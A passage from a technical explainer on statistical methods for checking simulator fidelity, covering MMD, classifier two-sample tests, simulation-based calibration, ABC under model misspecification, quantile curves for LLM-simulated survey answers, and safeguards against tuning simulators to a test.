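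Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is more general. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) introduces it by choosing some features of each outcome, averaging them over each distribution, and measuring the distance between the averages. If the only feature is x itself, MMD compares the means, so it is zero for the mean-matched waits. With x and x² as features, the averages are 1 and 1.5 for the simulator and 1 and 2 for the real waits, so the squared MMD is 0.25.

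Adding higher powers would reveal more differences, but nobody could list them all. A kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two outcomes are, makes the list unnecessary:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

With the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2σ²), computing the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is equivalent to comparing infinitely many features of the two distributions, and the MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. A kernel based on ordinary distance gives the energy distance.

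The bandwidth σ still matters when the samples are finite. If σ is very large, all outcomes look alike, and if it is very small, no two different outcomes look alike. MMD approaches zero in both cases, so a poor choice of σ can make a bad simulator look good. A common rule is to set σ to the median distance between points in the combined data.

The results also depend on the sample size and the number of dimensions. Bischoff and colleagues compared a two-dimensional distribution with several peaks to a single-peaked one with the same mean and covariance. With 50 samples from each, none of the distances they tried reliably separated the two, but the results had stabilized by 1,000 samples. They also compared two normal distributions that differed only by a shift in one dimension. As they raised the number of dimensions to 1,000, only a trained classifier consistently detected the shift.

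### Training a classifier to tell real from simulated

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to use a classifier to test whether two distributions are the same. The user labels real examples 1 and simulated examples 0, shuffles them, and holds some out. The user then trains a classifier on the rest and uses it to predict the labels of the held-out examples. If the distributions are the same, no classifier can average better than 50 per cent accuracy. In that case, the accuracy on n held-out examples has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) due to chance.

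An accuracy of 55 per cent on 100 examples is therefore unremarkable, while the same accuracy on 10,000 is overwhelming evidence of a difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the chance of detecting a difference. At the usual 5 per cent rate of false alarms, it gives these figures:

| Held-out examples | Accuracy needed | Detection if true accuracy is 55% | Detection if true accuracy is 51% |
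|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 26% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 94% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | Over 99.9% | 64% |

Rare events are especially hard to detect this way. Suppose a driving simulator is perfect except that it never produces a collision, while 1 per cent of real trajectories contain one. The best possible classifier identifies those trajectories and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 50.5 per cent. By the same formula, detecting this fault four times out of five would take about 62,000 held-out examples, whereas comparing collision rates on held-out data would take a few hundred trajectories. A general test has less power against a particular fault than a test designed for it, so it can't replace checks on the events that matter most.

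A classifier can also be too successful. The simulated waits are all multiples of half a minute and the real ones almost never are, so a classifier that looks at the decimals is right every time, whatever the rate. Its accuracy then gives no help in choosing the rate. Rounding the real waits up by the same rule removes this clue:

| Comparison with the real waits | Code at the true rate | Code at the fitted rate |
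|---|---|---|
| Energy distance, real waits as recorded | 0.092 | 0.074 |
| Energy distance, real waits rounded up | 0 | 0.045 |
| Best classifier, real waits as recorded | 100% | 100% |
| Best classifier, real waits rounded up | 50% | 55.9% |

The energy distance compares whole distributions, but before rounding it still gives a better score to the wrong rate, as the CRPS did. After rounding, both tests give a better score to the right one. Whether the user should round depends on the purpose. If the exact times matter, the classifier has detected a real fault in the program that somebody should fix. If they don't, rounding removes decimals that would otherwise hide the error in the rate.

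Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, use methods for explaining a model's predictions to find out how a classifier tells synthetic rows from real ones. One method shuffles a single column and measures how much worse the classifier gets. Another looks for the smallest change that would make the classifier label a synthetic row as real. In one of their examples, the classifier recognised synthetic rows by fractions in a column that should hold only whole numbers.

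The clue can also come from how the real data was stored. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined detectors on GenImage, which stores real photographs as JPEG files and generated images as PNG files. One detector appeared to improve when the images were heavily compressed, because the real photographs had already been compressed and changed less at first. Correcting for the file formats changed the results on compression but not the ranking of the detectors. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) restricted the compression quality and size of its training images so that detectors could not use either to tell real images from generated ones.

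A low accuracy can be just as misleading. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to data with several peaks, and the best possible classifier could tell the two apart with 65 per cent accuracy. Neural networks with too few training samples or too few hidden units reached only about 50 per cent, which is chance level. A developer can therefore make a simulator look realistic by training the classifier badly. A fair report should show that the same classifier can detect a known difference of similar size.

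The classifier test is more useful late in calibration than early, because accuracy stops distinguishing between simulators when the output of all of them is easy to tell from real data. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two models to images of the handwritten digit 1. One produced visibly better images, but the classifier perfectly separated both models' output from the real images.

Physicists still use classifier tests. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) uses a classifier to check a neural network's samples and reports the area under the curve of the classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. This area is 0.5 if the classifier is guessing and 1 if it separates the two sets of samples perfectly.

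### Simulation-based calibration

A failed predictive check leaves open whether the model or the inference is at fault. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a way to test the inference alone:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that value to create an artificial dataset.
3. Apply the inference method to the dataset and take L draws from the resulting posterior.
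4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than the value from step 1. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat all this N times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the inference is exact, the original value is another draw from the posterior, so every rank is equally likely. With L = 99 and N = 2,000, each of the 100 possible ranks should come up about 20 times, and about 99 per cent of the counts should lie between roughly 10 and 32.

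The shape of the histogram helps identify the fault. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide on average, and a U shape means they are too narrow. If the posterior draws tend to be too large, low ranks become too common. A single recovery test is much less informative, because a correct program sometimes misses the true value by chance and a program with far too wide posteriors nearly always covers it.

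Simulation-based calibration only checks calibration, which is why *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds the word "checking" to the name. The paper studies how the results depend on the quantity being ranked. This choice matters because a program that ignored the data and always returned the prior would produce a flat histogram for each parameter. Ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood, can expose this failure.

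The simulator supplies both the data and the model used for inference, so the procedure can pass even when the simulator misrepresents the world. Talts and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend predictive checks for testing the model. The waiting-time code would pass, just as it recovers a known rate from its own data. If step 2 used exact exponential waits and the inference were based on the mean, low ranks would be too common.

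### What inference does when no parameter fits

Real data can lie outside anything the simulator produces. Frazier, Robert and Rousseau (2017), in *Model Misspecification in ABC*, work out what approximate Bayesian computation does then. Write b₀ for the values that the real summary statistics settle at with plenty of data, and b(θ) for the values that the simulated ones settle at. The smallest distance between them is

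ε* = min over θ of d(b₀, b(θ))

For this method, the simulator is misspecified if ε* is above zero. Once the tolerance falls below ε*, the method accepts hardly any simulations. As the tolerance approaches ε* from above, the accepted values gather around the θ that gives the closest match. That θ depends on the chosen statistics and distance. For the waiting-time code, with the mean and variance as statistics, ε* is about 0.25, reached at a rate of 1.05.

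That rate happens to be nearly right, but the reported uncertainty can be badly wrong. Frazier and colleagues simulated normal data with mean 1 and fitted a model that assumes a variance of 1, using the sample mean and variance of 100 observations. They compared plain acceptance and rejection with two popular refinements, which use a linear regression or a neural network to correct each accepted value for the remaining mismatch in the statistics. The table shows how often the 95 per cent intervals contained the true mean:

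| True variance | Accept or reject | Linear correction | Neural correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (model correct) | 98.2% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 96.1% | 71.7% | 72.9% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 41.9% |

The linear correction gave intervals about 0.38 wide in every row, although the data in the last row were much noisier. At a variance of 3, intervals of that width centred on the sample mean would contain the true value about 73 per cent of the time. The correction must have caused the rest of the drop to 46 per cent by moving the estimates away from the sample mean. A refinement that works well with a correct model can therefore do harm when the model is wrong.

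Frazier and colleagues turn this into a diagnostic. They run the plain and the corrected method on the same data and measure the distance between the answers. They then repeat the comparison on data simulated from the model itself and use the 95th percentile of those distances as the threshold. In their example, the test detected the wrong variance 91 per cent of the time when the true variance was 2, and 97 per cent when it was 3.

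Their other diagnostic plots the share of accepted simulations against the tolerance. With one parameter and a correct model, the share falls roughly in a straight line as the tolerance shrinks. With a wrong model, it reaches zero sooner. The departure from a straight line became noticeable once the true variance exceeded about 1.33. Someone has to judge the plot by eye.

Both diagnostics depend on which statistics the user chooses. If a user calibrates the waiting-time code on the mean alone, ε* = 0 and neither method will flag a problem.

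Neural methods replace acceptance and rejection with a network trained on simulated data to estimate the posterior or the likelihood. If the real data are unlike any simulation, the network has to extrapolate. Good results on held-out simulations don't show that it will extrapolate well, because those simulations come from the same simulator. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* shows that the outcome can be unpredictable. It fits a model whose series always have a variance of at least 1 to artificial "real" data with a variance near zero and no correlation between successive values. The model's one parameter controls that correlation, so the sensible estimate is zero. Approximate Bayesian computation gave this estimate, as did a network that estimated the posterior directly. A network that estimated the likelihood gave a value at the edge of the permitted range,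 and a method that assumed normally distributed statistics favoured several wrong values.

That review, from March 2025, found little theory about how neural methods behave with a wrong model. Newer work concentrates on making inference robust. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) fits the gap between model and data as part of the inference. Tomaselli and colleagues include a goodness-of-fit test alongside their robust estimates, so a user can detect a wrong model as well as limit its effect on the estimates. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) aims for formal guarantees, and *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses real data without known parameter values. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*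 (2026) addresses model criticism in biology.

Robust inference can protect the parameter estimates without improving the simulator. A fitted error term may absorb a solver's mistakes, a missing process or bad labels. Its size alone doesn't show which, so users still need to check before they rely on the simulator's output.

### Quantile curves for simulated survey answers

A simulator that is accurate on average may fail badly in a few situations. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) estimates how the error varies across situations, such as the questions in a survey, without assuming anything about how the simulator works.

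For each question, the method uses the human answers to calculate a confidence interval for the true human average, then takes the largest squared error consistent with that interval. Suppose 500 people's answers average 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the simulated answers average 0.50. The squared error between these two averages is 0.09. But with the paper's settings, the true human average could be as low as 0.095, so the method records (0.50 − 0.095)², or 0.16. Sorting the recorded errors across all the questions gives a curve V, where V(0.9), for example, is the value that 90 per cent of them stay below.

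The guarantee concerns a new question from the same population of questions. With high probability over the calibration data, its error Δ satisfies

P(Δ ≤ V(γτ + 1 − γ)) ≥ τ − correction

for every level τ between 0 and 1. Here γ is the average confidence level of the intervals. Some intervals miss the true average, so the user has to read the curve at a point slightly above τ. The correction shrinks as the number of questions grows.

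Lin and colleagues tested four language models from 2024 and 2025 on 235 questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-4o's errors were the most consistent across questions, closely followed by GPT-5 mini's, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 did much worse on their worst questions. All four beat uniformly random answers on more than 80 per cent of the questions. A simple method that uses people's answers to similar questions also did well over most of the range, which makes the language models' results less impressive.

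The formal guarantee is weak at this sample size. Even with a sharper version of the theorem, a nominal level of 80 per cent guarantees only about 69.5 per cent coverage. In another test, the team calibrated on 200 questions and predicted the human average for the other 35. At a target of 50 per cent, GPT-4o's intervals contained 32 of the 35 averages, but their mean width was 1.01 on a scale 2 units long. At 80 per cent, the interval spanned the entire scale. The theorem also assumes that the questions are a random sample and that their answers are independent, but the survey's designers chose the questions and the same people answered many of them.

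The main results compare only average answers, which a simulator can match without reproducing how opinions are spread. The method also allows other measures. Lin and colleagues compared the full distributions of answers on a set of American opinion questions with five options each, and GPT-4o was again closest over most of the range. On school mathematics questions, they compared the share of correct answers, and several models did no better than random choice.

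### Baselines and deliberate faults

An energy distance of 0.05 or a realism score of 0.78 means little without a baseline. An oracle baseline gives the best achievable value. Bischoff and colleagues obtain one by measuring the distance between two separate samples of real data. This distance is rarely exactly zero because both samples are finite. If simulated data are no further from real data than real data are from each other, the test has detected no fault, and only more data or a different test could reveal one.

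At the other end of the scale, a baseline that ignores context shows how much of the score a simulator can get without knowing anything about the situation. Random survey answers serve this purpose, as did the single average distribution that outscored SHRED. The useful number is the simulator's position between the two:

position = (score − context-free score) / (oracle score − context-free score)

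A simulator score of 0.78 is excellent if the baselines are 0.50 and 0.80, but poor if they are 0.77 and 0.90. However, when an oracle copies the recordings, the labelling errors it reproduces are scored as fully correct.

Neither baseline shows which faults the score can detect. To find out, the tester adds a known fault to good data and checks whether the score gets worse. Cornelisse did this by marking artificial collisions in copied recordings. The diagnostic of Frazier and colleagues was tested the same way, with a wrong variance as the fault.

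It helps to add each fault at several strengths, because a score may detect large errors but miss small ones. For example, by removing the collisions from 1 per cent of trajectories, a developer would learn in advance that a classifier test with 1,000 examples would almost never detect a fault that small. It also helps to make changes that shouldn't matter, such as saving all the images in the same new format. If the score changes, it is measuring an artifact. These trials cover only the faults that somebody thought of, but they take little work because they need no new real data and no recalibration.

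### When a test becomes the target

A developer who adjusts a simulator until it passes a test has calibrated it on that test. Even the strongest tests have been used this way. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* describes one method that adds MMD to a neural network's training loss and another that uses a classifier's accuracy as the distance in approximate Bayesian computation. Generative adversarial networks train a generator against a classifier from the start. Once that classifier can no longer tell generated data from real data, its failure is not evidence of realism, and a new classifier trained from scratch may still find differences.

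The objection is weaker against a true distance than against a mean or a collision rate, which many wrong simulators can match. As with a strictly proper score, optimising the distance leads to the right answer if the developer has enough data, accurate labels and a simulator that can reproduce the target. If one of these conditions fails, the developer can still fit an artifact. For the unrounded waits, for example, the wrong rate gave a lower energy distance than the right one.

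One safeguard is a sealed test, which uses data or statistics kept from the developers until the end. The protection weakens each time the developers see a result. Suppose sampling noise lets a faulty simulator pass the test 10 per cent of the time. If a developer submits ten versions with the same fault, and the noise is independent each time, the chance that at least one passes is 65 per cent. Waymo's limit of three submissions every 30 days slows these repeated attempts but doesn't prevent them.

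Rotating the test statistics makes it harder for developers to tune a simulator to them, because they don't know which ones will come next. If two statistics in a pool of 50 would reveal a certain fault, and an examiner picks five at random for each new version, the examiner has a 19 per cent chance of catching the fault in any one round and an 88 per cent chance over ten rounds. Developers who know the whole pool can still tune to it, but matching 50 varied statistics is harder than matching five, and a simulator that matches all 50 is more likely to be right about other statistics.

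Sealing a test also makes the simulator harder to repair. A developer who learns only that it failed doesn't know what to fix, and once the developer examines the failure, the test is no longer sealed. Secrecy makes faults in the score harder to find, too. Cornelisse and the SHRED team could expose problems in Waymo's score because the scoring rules and most of the recordings were public. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring program and enough data to test it, and seal only the final examples.

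Even a perfectly sealed test can contain the same artifact as the public data if both come from the same instruments. The best data for a sealed test therefore come from a different kind of measurement. For driving, that could be a small set of scenes in which people have checked every collision by hand.
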